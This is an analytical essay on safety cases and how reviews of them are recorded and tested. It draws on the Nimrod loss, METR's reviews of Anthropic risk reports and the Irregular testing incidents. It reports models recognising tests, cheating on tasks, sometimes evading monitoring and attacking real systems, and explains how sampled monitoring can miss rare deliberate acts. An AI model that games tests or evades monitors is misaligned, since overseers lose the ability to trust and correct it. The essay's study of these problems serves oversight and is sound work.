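The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is weak and consists mostly of the opinions of people who use them. Haddon-Cave's opinion carries some weight because he had no reason to soften his criticism of the method, yet he still called safety cases "invaluable" in his 2017 speech after listing their failures. He supported that view with experience and argument rather than a comparison of accident rates.

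He also claimed in the Review that a proper safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. That is plausible, because hazard H73 was already on the list and somebody only had to assess it competently. But he was judging one aircraft whose fate he already knew, so his claim doesn't show how often a good safety case prevents an accident.

Better evidence would be hard to get because major accidents are rare. Suppose a fleet loses one aircraft every ten years on average, and better safety cases would halve that rate. The chance of a decade without a loss would be 61% with the improvement and 37% without it. A decade without a loss would therefore be only about 1.6 times as likely if the safety cases had worked. A much larger fleet or a much longer wait would give a clearer answer, but the aircraft and the crews' training would probably change in the meantime.

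Organisations also tend to reform many things at once. The British government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, and a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, began work in April 2010 (MAA, 2014). If accidents fell afterwards, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better safety cases. The government rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", which he had hoped would remind authors to manage risk and not assume safety. The regulator's manual, MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the Nimrod to illustrate common pitfalls.

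A board or regulator therefore has some reason to require safety cases, since careful analysis can expose hazards that people would otherwise miss. But it has no good estimate of how much safer these safety cases make a system. The Nimrod case also suggests that a bad safety case can do harm. Haddon-Cave thought some had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security.

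### What carries over to AI?

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI safety depends on organisations, incentives and communication as much as safety in older industries does. They think many researchers focus too much on the model, because accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. They also reject concern about existential risk from hypothetical future AI. That position is much more contestable, but their points about organisations don't depend on it.

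The argument from past success applies most directly to frontier AI. A developer may argue that a new model is safe because the previous one caused no serious harm, or that Model M is safe on the company's internal network because customers have used it without trouble. Both arguments need a reason to believe that nothing relevant has changed. The Nimrod's managers overlooked what had changed over thirty years, and Boeing relied on a record from a different aircraft.

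AI developers also know more about their systems than the people who approve them, as Boeing did. They usually choose the tests and hold the logs, so an outside body can depend on them even if its staff have no wish to please them. An outside evaluator's role can be as unclear as QinetiQ's was, and a board may then mistake approval of one part of a safety case for approval of the whole.

Google DeepMind's scheming case also left ten defeaters unresolved, which had much the same status as the Nimrod's open hazards. The important difference is that DeepMind published its doubts, so outsiders could object to them. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE kept quiet about how many hazards it had left open.

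In other ways the Nimrod was an easier problem than frontier AI. Fuel near a hot pipe is a familiar danger, and a competent engineer who read the entry for H73 could have gone to look at the pipe. A fuel coupling also leaks the same way whether or not an inspector is present, whereas a model that recognises its tests may behave differently during them. A reviewer could therefore read every page of the safety case and still not know what the model can do. The Nimrod reviewers failed at basic diligence, and more of it might have saved the aircraft, but the same diligence may not be enough for AI, even though it is necessary.

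AI systems also change much faster than aircraft. The design faults in XV230 lay dormant for 17 to 37 years, while a developer may replace a model within months. A developer therefore has less time to become complacent about any one model, but it also gathers less evidence from the model's use. If an AI inquiry took two years, as Haddon-Cave's did, its findings might describe a model the developer had already retired.

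The authorities could ground every 737 MAX after the second crash because airlines knew where their aircraft were. A developer can likewise withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights that other people have downloaded. Mistakenly approving the release of a model's weights would therefore be harder to correct than approving the MAX was.

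## What have outside reviewers of frontier AI risk reports agreed to?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has published outside reviews of several of Anthropic's risk reports. In them, METR states which arguments it accepted, which it doubted, and what Anthropic let it see. For the Nimrod safety case, it took an official inquiry to establish what QinetiQ had read before approving it.

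METR published three such reviews between October 2025 and May 2026. It agreed with Anthropic each time that the risk was very low, but it accepted less of Anthropic's reasoning with each review. In the third, it judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion.

The first two reviews concern sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first report as practice for obligations Anthropic might later have under its own policy. The third review concerns models that could automate scientific research. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI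 companies give it access to and free use of their models.

| | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| Anthropic's conclusion | Risk very low but not negligible | Risk very low but not negligible | Risk very low |
| Did METR agree? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
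| Arguments METR accepted | The model is unreliable at long, complex tasks. | Training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and tests found none. | The model can't fully automate AI research. |
| Arguments METR doubted | The model can't hide its reasoning, and has no stable dangerous goals. | The model couldn't hide such goals from the tests. | A staff survey can rule out the risk. |
| Evidence METR added | Experience with earlier models | Weeks of public use without a major incident | METR's own tests, and months of public use |
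| What METR saw | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | A private supplement, including the survey questions |
| What the public report left out | Details of training, data filtering and internal research | Five passages | No marked passages, but much of the evidence |

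### The 2025 pilot

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4 is unreliable at long, complex tasks. They "mostly" agreed with the other two general claims on which Anthropic based its report, that the model can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. They also agreed that each of the nine routes to sabotage Anthropic examined, such as planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models, added little risk.

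Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was very unlikely to have deceived its testers, because it would have had to plan the deception without writing any of it down. METR's main objection was that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a goal, might not be complex enough to need written reasoning, and that training could have made it a habit. A model could deceive testers in these ways and still be unable to hide its reasoning on a hard task. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities.

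The review also led Anthropic to correct its report. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. Such a penalty might teach a model to stop mentioning its goals rather than give them up. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the model's written reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Over successive drafts, the number of issues METR listed fell from six significant and 17 minor to three significant and nine minor.

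METR depended on Anthropic to find that mistake. It was able to interview only one employee to check the company's other answers, and that employee's account was not substantially inconsistent with them. It could not directly verify the estimates of computing power that Anthropic used to compare Opus 4 with earlier models.

### Opus 4.6: agreement without one of the main claims

One of Anthropic's four main claims about Opus 4.6 was that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marked agreement with this claim as "Uncertain". The reviewers expected models to recognise the test scenarios as artificial, and they knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In METR's own tests of the longest tasks the models could complete, Opus 4.6 cheated in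 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although METR had not checked the two models in quite the same way.

METR could still accept the conclusion, because a model with hidden goals also needs the ability to act on them. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 could not reason secretly or plan far enough ahead to do ambitious harm while the company's security and monitoring were in place. METR agreed, but had a significant reservation because Anthropic had not directly measured how well the model could reason in secret when pushed to do its best. Preliminary METR results also suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring.

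METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. This example assumes that the 10% means one session in ten, chosen at random, and that the monitor catches all misbehavior in those sessions. Anthropic would then have an 88% chance of catching a model at least once if it misbehaved in 20 sessions, but only a 10% chance if it misbehaved in one. Such monitoring would therefore probably miss a rare, deliberate act.

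METR's agreement also assumes that the safeguards operate as Anthropic described them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Thezvi, 2026) lists the lapses that Anthropic disclosed the following August, including one involving unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A claim about what a model can do under monitoring does not apply to unmonitored sessions.

### Automated research: a different argument for the same conclusion

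Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and therefore posed little risk of automating dangerous research. The model had scored so well on most of the relevant tests that the results could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that no participant thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to its tools.

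METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes flaws in the survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 0.1%. Three participants first answered that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five, but not the people who had given reassuring answers.

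Anthropic had also miscounted, because one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. A reviewer who works from a developer's summary can easily repeat the developer's mistake, as METR did when it wrote in its March review that all five changed their answers. It learned otherwise only when Anthropic shared more information for the May review.

Anthropic's warrant was that a model's inability to fully automate research is enough to consider the risk low for now. METR marked this "Uncertain" too, and even a perfect survey would not have established it. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. METR also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

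METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the company's argument for it inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports that the model had substantially automated any risky field after months of public use. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. A board member who heard only that METR agreed would therefore misunderstand the review.

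In both reviews of Opus 4.6, METR based some of its confidence on what happened after the release. Anthropic could not have used that evidence when it decided to release the model, so METR's later agreement doesn't show that the decision was justified at the time. A few months without reported problems is also better evidence about the model's capabilities than about hidden goals. Users would probably have noticed and told people if Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job, but a model that had hidden goals and was waiting for a better opportunity would look much the same in its first months as a harmless one.

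Each agreement applies to a particular model and version of the document. METR wrote that its May review does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then assessed separately. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for that model, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. Anyone who had endorsed the first version would have endorsed a broader claim than the clarified one.

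METR wrote two versions of each 2026 review, one of the report as first submitted and one that took account of Anthropic's corrections. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from the second version. METR (2026) recommends reading the first version. The second describes the corrected report fairly but does not show how much the reviewers had objected to.

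### When METR disagreed

In another risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the public report and a private version. In November it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reported.

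METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That is compatible with "not yet twice as fast", and the two figures have different baselines and dates. METR may have objected more to the impression the August report left than to any one number.

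Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings and redacted heavily. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

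Reviewers' conclusions can depend on whether they have access to unreleased models. Using Anthropic's index of test scores, METR found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Thezvi thinks someone with only the public models could reasonably have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

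In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence. METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret some of the data, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be, because both relied on Anthropic's data. They may still disagree about what those conclusions imply. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, based on her own reading of the findings and of Anthropic's policy, that the company has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its position relative to that threshold.

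The November findings show that METR will criticise Anthropic in public. The three earlier agreements don't show how often it would do so, because they all involve the same reviewer and a developer that volunteered. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of either 2026 review, although it let METR say publicly that they were under way, so people could have noticed if one never appeared. A separate METR pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), gave the participating companies no veto, but METR warned that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

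### What did the reviewers leave out?

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had two sections on chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed neither, and the sabotage reports excluded the risk of helping novices make biological weapons. METR's three agreements therefore don't support Anthropic's claims about these weapons.

The omission mattered in August, when Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". It also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The misalignment change doesn't show that METR was wrong in March, since Anthropic had built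 more capable models by August.

The agreement reported for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 was even narrower. Anthropic described external testing as consistent with its finding on how much AI speeds up AI research, which was an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. A tester who measured 1.6 times and another who measured 10 times would both have results consistent with that estimate but very different views of the danger.

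Measuring research speed also can't show whether Opus 5.5 would help build a weapon or has hidden goals. Anthropic would need outside testers to have examined those subjects before it could claim outside support for its findings on them. A phrase such as "external testing was consistent with our findings" is useful only if the company names the tester and the finding.

### Four developers and one testing company

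Developers also rely on outside companies to run dangerous tests safely. Irregular, an Israeli startup with about 45 employees, measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular typically tells the model it is in a safe testing environment, often without an internet connection, and should do whatever is necessary to reach its goal.

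In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests. The test machines had been connected to the internet by mistake. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and that Irregular called all three cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Google made a similar disclosure in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had notified all four developers in late July.

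All four developers had relied on Irregular when they assumed that the test machines were offline. Irregular's mistake was therefore a common-cause error, and the developers' shared confidence in the set-up did not amount to four independent checks.

Developers can't easily spread their tests among more companies. An AI executive quoted in Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor* said that few organisations have the skills for this work, and named METR and Apollo Research as two others. One advantage of a shared tester is that a single discovery can protect all its clients. Anthropic noticed signs in its own data that Claude might have reached the internet, and told Irregular within days of starting to look. Meta learned of its incident from Irregular.

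In its three reviews, METR did not test the assumption that an outside tester's machines are offline. METR considered whether a model could escape from Anthropic's control, but according to Irregular, no model had to break out of a sealed environment in these incidents. A reviewer could have correctly concluded that a model could not escape a sealed environment and still not have checked that the environment was sealed.

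The incidents are less clear evidence about the models. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepted that the company had made an error, but said the models then made things worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Models from several developers attacked real organisations once they had the opportunity, which is worrying. But Irregular had asked them to attack targets, and Anthropic's models, at least, had been told that they had no internet access. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show that they would knowingly attack a real organisation, though it does show that a developer can't count on a model to notice that a test has gone wrong and stop.

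On 7 August, Martin reported that Irregular had declined to say whether any other clients were affected. According to Constantin, Irregular had already told Google. Irregular may have been obliged to keep this confidential, but anyone who took its silence to mean that the other developers' tests were safe would have been wrong about Google for another six weeks.

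## How can a review record be examined?

A finished safety case can look the same whether its reviewers found nothing wrong or raised serious doubts and later dropped them. To find out why the reviewers agreed, a board or regulator needs the review record, meaning all the drafts, comments, defeaters, replies, votes, dissents and sign-offs from the review.

A final report can leave out most of the analysis behind it. In an experiment described in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. They assigned each agent a belief about the answer but told it to analyse the data rigorously. Every agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs reported different, and often opposite, conclusions from the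 same data.

An AI reviewer still found no major error of method in 137 of the 160 reports. Three people with PhD-level statistical training then reviewed each of 40 reports, without knowing which belief the agent had started with or that it was an AI. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40.

These reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, while the logs showed how the agents had arrived at it. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and the model they reported tended to support their belief more than the average model from their last round did.

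A safety team could unintentionally do something similar by scoring a test in several reasonable ways and reporting the result that looked best. Miao and colleagues suggest running many defensible analyses and checking how unusual the reported result is among them. When they did this for a set of human studies of immigration, 13.5% of the reported results were among the most extreme 5%. Reviewers of a full safety case may do better because it contains more detail than the summaries in this experiment, but they can't judge results that the developer left out.

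### Five claims and three reviewers

Suppose a company wants 200 of its engineers to use Model M as a coding agent for three months. Version 1 of the safety case makes five claims:

- **Claim 1 (top-level claim):** Model M is safe enough for this use.
- **Claim 2:** Model M can't break into protected systems.
- **Claim 3:** The company's monitors would catch an attempt within an hour.
- **Claim 4:** Access limits keep Model M out of critical systems.
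- **Claim 5 (warrant):** A model that can't break in, would be caught within an hour and has no access to critical systems is safe enough for this use.

The company's head of safety, an outside auditor and an inspector from the regulator review the case. By version 3 all of them accept all five claims, and the board receives a page with fifteen ticks. Somebody who has the whole record can go further:

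1. Rebuild the argument as it stood at each version.
2. List each party's verdict on every claim, with the reason given.
3. Trace each defeater from its first mention to whatever happened to it.
4. Mark where one party relied on another.
5. Compare the verdicts that reviewers wrote alone with the later joint ones.

Comparing the versions shows that a step in the argument no longer holds. In version 3, claim 3 is that an attempt will be caught within a day, but claim 5 still requires it to be caught within an hour. The top-level claim therefore no longer follows from the others, although its wording is unchanged.

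The next table shows what the reviewers wrote on their own about version 1, a week before the panel met.

| Claim | Head of safety | Auditor | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe enough | Accepts: it follows from the rest | Rejects, because of claim 2 | Rejects, because of claim 3 |
| 2. Can't break in | Accepts: read the test logs | Rejects: Model M may have recognised the tests | Accepts: the auditor is checking this |
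| 3. Caught within an hour | Accepts: ran the monitoring trial | Accepts: read the trial data | Rejects: the trial covered only office hours |
| 4. No critical access | Accepts: tested the limits | Accepts: the head of safety tested them | Accepts: the auditor is satisfied |
| 5. Warrant | Accepts, no reason given | No verdict | Accepts, no reason given |

The fifteen ticks began as ten acceptances, four rejections and one blank. Only four of the acceptances were based on the reviewer's own examination of the evidence, and three of those came from the head of safety, who works for the company.

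All three reviewers accepted claim 4 from the start, but their agreement was based on a single test. The inspector relied on the auditor, who relied on the head of safety. The inspector also relied on the auditor for claim 2, which the auditor had rejected.

The record also contains four defeaters:

| Doubt | Raised by | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test of the access limits left out a backup server. | Head of safety | Engineers tested the server, and the limits worked. | Answered with evidence |
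| The monitoring trial covered only office hours. | Inspector | In a night trial, the monitors took up to nine hours. The company changed "an hour" to "a day". | Claim reworded |
| An engineer might give Model M extra permissions by mistake. | Inspector | The company estimated the risk, a director accepted it, and staff will check permissions weekly. | Residual doubt |
| Model M may have recognised the practice networks. | Auditor | Version 2 lists it as "under investigation". Version 3 doesn't mention it. | Disappeared |

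After a claim is reworded, someone has to check that it still supports the claims above it. Nobody did that here, which is why the hour in claim 5 remained.

The inspector stopped objecting to claim 3 after a new trial and a new wording, so the record contains a reason for the change, even if it wasn't good enough. The auditor stopped objecting to claim 2 at the meeting, where the minutes read only "discussed, all agreed". The head of safety may have had a convincing answer, or the auditor may have been outnumbered and wanted the meeting to end. Discussion is supposed to change people's minds, so moving towards the majority isn't suspicious in itself, but the examiner should ask the auditor what new fact or argument came up between the two verdicts.

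These findings give the board reasons to send the case back, though they don't show that Model M is unsafe. Someone needs to settle whether Model M recognised the tests, reconcile the hour with the day, repeat the access test independently, and justify claim 5.

### What should a team write down about a doubt?

Real records are seldom so tidy. Teams often track defeaters inconsistently and record little about how they resolved them, as Gohar, Hunter and colleagues found in *Defeater Cards* (2026). They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, then designed a standard card to meet them. The card has a version number, a date and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual. The rest covers six questions:

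- **What** claim or evidence does the doubt affect, and where did the doubt come from?
- **Why** does it matter, and what does it assume?
- **Who** raised it, with what expertise or software?
- **When** does the problem arise?
- **Where** in the system does it apply?
- **How** will people deal with it, how reliable is that remedy, and what risk is left?

One example concerns a small drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumes that this makes detection more reliable. But if the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify shared errors, and the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card for this doubt includes a proposed remedy and a note that some drones can't use it.

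The card also shows how easily a review record can become hard to trace. It labels the affected claim C3.2 and says the system "identifies and classifies" hazards, while the accompanying text labels it G1.2 and says the system "identifies" them. A reader can tell that these are meant to be the same claim, but an examiner with 300 cards and three versions of a safety case might not be able to. The difference in wording could also matter, because it affects whether the drone has to classify hazards.

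Gohar and colleagues want teams to keep rejected arguments too, because they can be as informative as accepted ones. In the Model M record, the auditor's doubt would have had its own card, which would have stayed open even if version 3 left the doubt out. The card also has space for disagreements, where the auditor could have explained why they changed their mind.

The evidence for the cards is still limited. Gohar and colleagues worked through two examples, from drones and molecular programming, and published twelve more cards covering seven systems. They haven't yet studied how other people use the cards. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out, misclassifies or selects doubts to make a case look stronger than it is. For example, a team could fill in many cards about minor problems but none about the warrant.

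### What do agreement statistics measure?

A board might also receive a figure for how closely reviewers agree. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 claims. They accept the same 90, and each rejects five that the other accepts.

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer accepts** | 90 | 5 |
| **First reviewer rejects** | 5 | 0 |

The two reviewers agree on 90% of claims, slightly less than the 90.5% expected by chance. Each accepts 95% of claims, so if they chose independently at random at that rate, they would both accept 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95) and both reject 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05).

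Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond chance. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that. With raw agreement p₀ and chance agreement pₑ, it is:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

The reviewers agree on nine claims in ten, and slightly less often than if they had rolled dice.

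Kappa is sensitive to how common each verdict is, which statisticians call the prevalence problem. Suppose the reviewers both accept 45 claims, both reject 45, and disagree on ten. Raw agreement is again 90%, but chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.80. Because most of their reports passed, Miao and colleagues avoided kappa and used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the table above, kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is about 0.89, so a company could truthfully report whichever it preferred.

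The four counts are more useful than any of these summaries, especially the count of zero for claims that both reviewers rejected. If all ten rejections were correct, each reviewer missed every fault the other found, so there are probably more faults that both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two rounds of trapping, and one version of their method gives a total of about 35 faulty claims here, 25 of them undetected. This estimate is extremely rough because there was no overlap. It also assumes that the reviewers work independently, and if they tend to miss the same faults, the true number could be higher. Still, a board that saw only "90% agreement" would be unlikely to guess that a quarter of the claims might contain unnoticed faults.

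A perfect kappa shows only that the reviewers agreed. If both reject the same 10 claims and accept the same 90, kappa is 1, even if one misleading test led them to reject 10 true claims and accept some false ones.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a rubric for judging the claims in alignment papers. It has eight principles, such as independent verification and explicit accounting for uncertainty, and a coder scores each paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle. Navaie audited eight papers and reports agreement of 0.79, measured by a kappa statistic weighted so that larger disagreements count for more.

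The second coder scored only three of the eight papers, which gives 24 pairs of scores. The two coders matched on 20 of them, a raw agreement of 83%. Navaie's team did the coding itself, and Navaie acknowledges that the small overlap leaves a lot of uncertainty. The figure modestly supports the paper's limited claim that people other than the author can apply the rubric. It doesn't show that high-scoring papers are right, since a perfectly documented study can still have a false result.

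Close agreement between coders doesn't guarantee that the author summarises their scores correctly. Navaie describes the scores for independent verification as near zero in every group, but the published averages are 0.75 for one group of four papers, 1 for each of two other groups, and 0 for the remaining two.

### Can language models do the reviewing?

Checking a long safety case by hand is slow. One for air traffic control may have over 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). To test whether language models could help, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases, including one for a pain-relief pump. Each model judged four things: whether the argument could be followed, whether its structure was correct, whether its wording was clear and complete, and whether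 its premises supported its conclusion. With three kinds of prompt and five runs of each combination, there were 960 reviews.

The models rated the cases from 1 (no errors) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average ratings were fairly similar, all between 2.5 and 3.75, but they hardly agreed on individual ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, ran from −0.16 to 0.15. The prevalence problem may partly explain the low kappa values, because most ratings were near the middle of the scale. Even so, the similar averages are poor evidence that the models found the same faults.

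Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of faults to mark the reviews against. One co-author worked out guidelines with a colleague, then rated every review on a scale where 1 was best. With only a basic prompt, the models' average usefulness scores ranged from 3.15 to 4.65, depending on the model and the task. With step-by-step instructions and a worked example, they ranged from 1.9 to 3.9. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. All the ratings came from one person, although that person had expertise in the field.

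The pump case is more informative because it contained errors that Yu and colleagues knew about. Several claims had duplicate labels, and some had no support. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicate labels but often missed some, and they sometimes missed the unsupported claims. Gemini also flagged a supported claim as unsupported, apparently because it shared a label with an unsupported one.

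All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and current ones would probably do better. A company could already use a model for jobs whose results a person can quickly check, such as listing every claim whose wording changed between versions or every tick given without a reason. Counting a model's approval as a verdict is riskier, particularly if the developer also used a model to write the safety case. The reviewing model may then make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the case, and people may skim a long, fluent review instead of checking it.

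### Would the reviewers notice a fault?

A review record may show that a reviewer gave a reason for accepting a claim. It can't show whether the reviewer would have objected if the claim had been wrong, so someone has to test that.

An examiner can estimate how many faults a review misses by planting some. The examiner adds ten faults to a copy of the safety case and gives it to reviewers who know that it may contain planted faults. Suppose they find eight of the planted faults and twelve real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers found about 80% of the real faults, so there were about fifteen and about three remain.

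That calculation is only a rough guide. A reviewer who catches eight of ten planted faults might, over many trials, catch anything from under half to nearly all. Planted faults are also likely to be easier to catch than real ones. An examiner can change a number or make an argument circular in five minutes, but may struggle to plant the absence of a hazard nobody has thought of. A good result therefore shows only that the reviewers were paying attention, but a bad one is a serious warning. The examiner must also keep a sealed list of the faults and make sure nobody uses the altered copy to make a decision.

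A second test is to ask whether the approval would still be given without a particular premise. For Model M, the examiner could ask the head of safety whether they would still accept claim 1 if the break-in tests had never happened. If so, those tests contributed nothing to that approval, however prominent they are in the document. If the head of safety would also accept claim 1 with any one of claims 2, 3 and 4 removed, the safeguards may be redundant, since any two would be enough. Or the approval may rest on something outside the case, such as a general feeling that Model M is harmless.

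People aren't always good at predicting what they would have done, so a better version gives different reviewers different documents. Suppose ten reviewers read the full case and nine accept it, while another ten read a copy without the break-in tests and eight accept it. That would suggest the tests didn't matter much to the verdict, although groups this small would reveal only a large effect. Finding twenty qualified reviewers would be expensive, but a regulator could spread the exercise over several cases.

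The third method is a blind second review, in which a new reviewer sees the case and its evidence but not the earlier verdicts. The reviewers in Miao and colleagues' experiment worked blind, though they judged data analyses rather than safety cases. On average they passed 69% of the reports, and AC1 between pairs of them was 0.30. At that pass rate, this means pairs agreed on only about 60% of reports, so a reversal by a single second reviewer could easily be chance. Several blind reviewers, or a second reviewer who has to write out detailed reasons, would be more informative.

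Developers will prepare best for the checks they expect, so Navaie proposes choosing some claims by lottery for independent verification. Suppose a case has 40 claims and the examiner checks five at random. If ten claims are hollow, there is a 78% chance of catching at least one. If only one is hollow, the chance is 12.5%. A lottery is therefore likely to detect widespread box-ticking but could easily miss a single fatal error. The examiner should always check the claims that the whole case depends on and use the lottery for the rest. Navaie says the scheme still needs trials.

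### Do the people who sign understand the case?

A good safety case used to be decent evidence that its writers understood the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this evidence is becoming less reliable, because companies are in a hurry and AI can produce a coherent document even if nobody has thought it through. The paper proposes that the person who makes a safety decision should have to show that they understand it.

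Their method has two parts. The first, the Understanding Basis, is a safety case with extra analysis of why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. Its authors check four things:

- **Internal coherence:** the argument holds together and withstands its defeaters.
- **Tethering:** evidence supports it.
- **Felicitous falsehoods:** its simplifications are "true enough" for this decision. One candidate was the assumption that stealth in an AI is like stealth in a person.
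- **External coherence:** it fits what people know from elsewhere, and its authors have explained any surprises.

A safety case can look coherent because its authors left out awkward facts, removed dissent, or narrowed the system's boundary to exclude a problem, so the method includes questions about how they achieved coherence. On a quick reading, version 3 of the Model M case would look more coherent than version 2, mainly because it no longer includes the auditor's doubt.

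In the second part, the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to decide and gives evidence for that claim. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each of these four, the decision-maker has to show five capabilities. The table presents the capabilities as questions for the inspector in the Model M review.

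| Capability | A question for the inspector |
|---|---|
| Reason | Why would claims 2 to 4 make Model M safe enough? |
| Explain | What is the argument, in your own words? |
| Predict | What happens to it if the monitors take a day instead of an hour? |
| Challenge | How could forty failed break-ins be misleading? |
| Revise | What would have to change before you could approve 2,000 users? |

An inspector who could answer the third question would have caught the broken step. Barrett and colleagues also suggest having the decision-maker who signs the case defend it without help from AI, or respond to a plausible AI-written text with a deliberately planted logical flaw.

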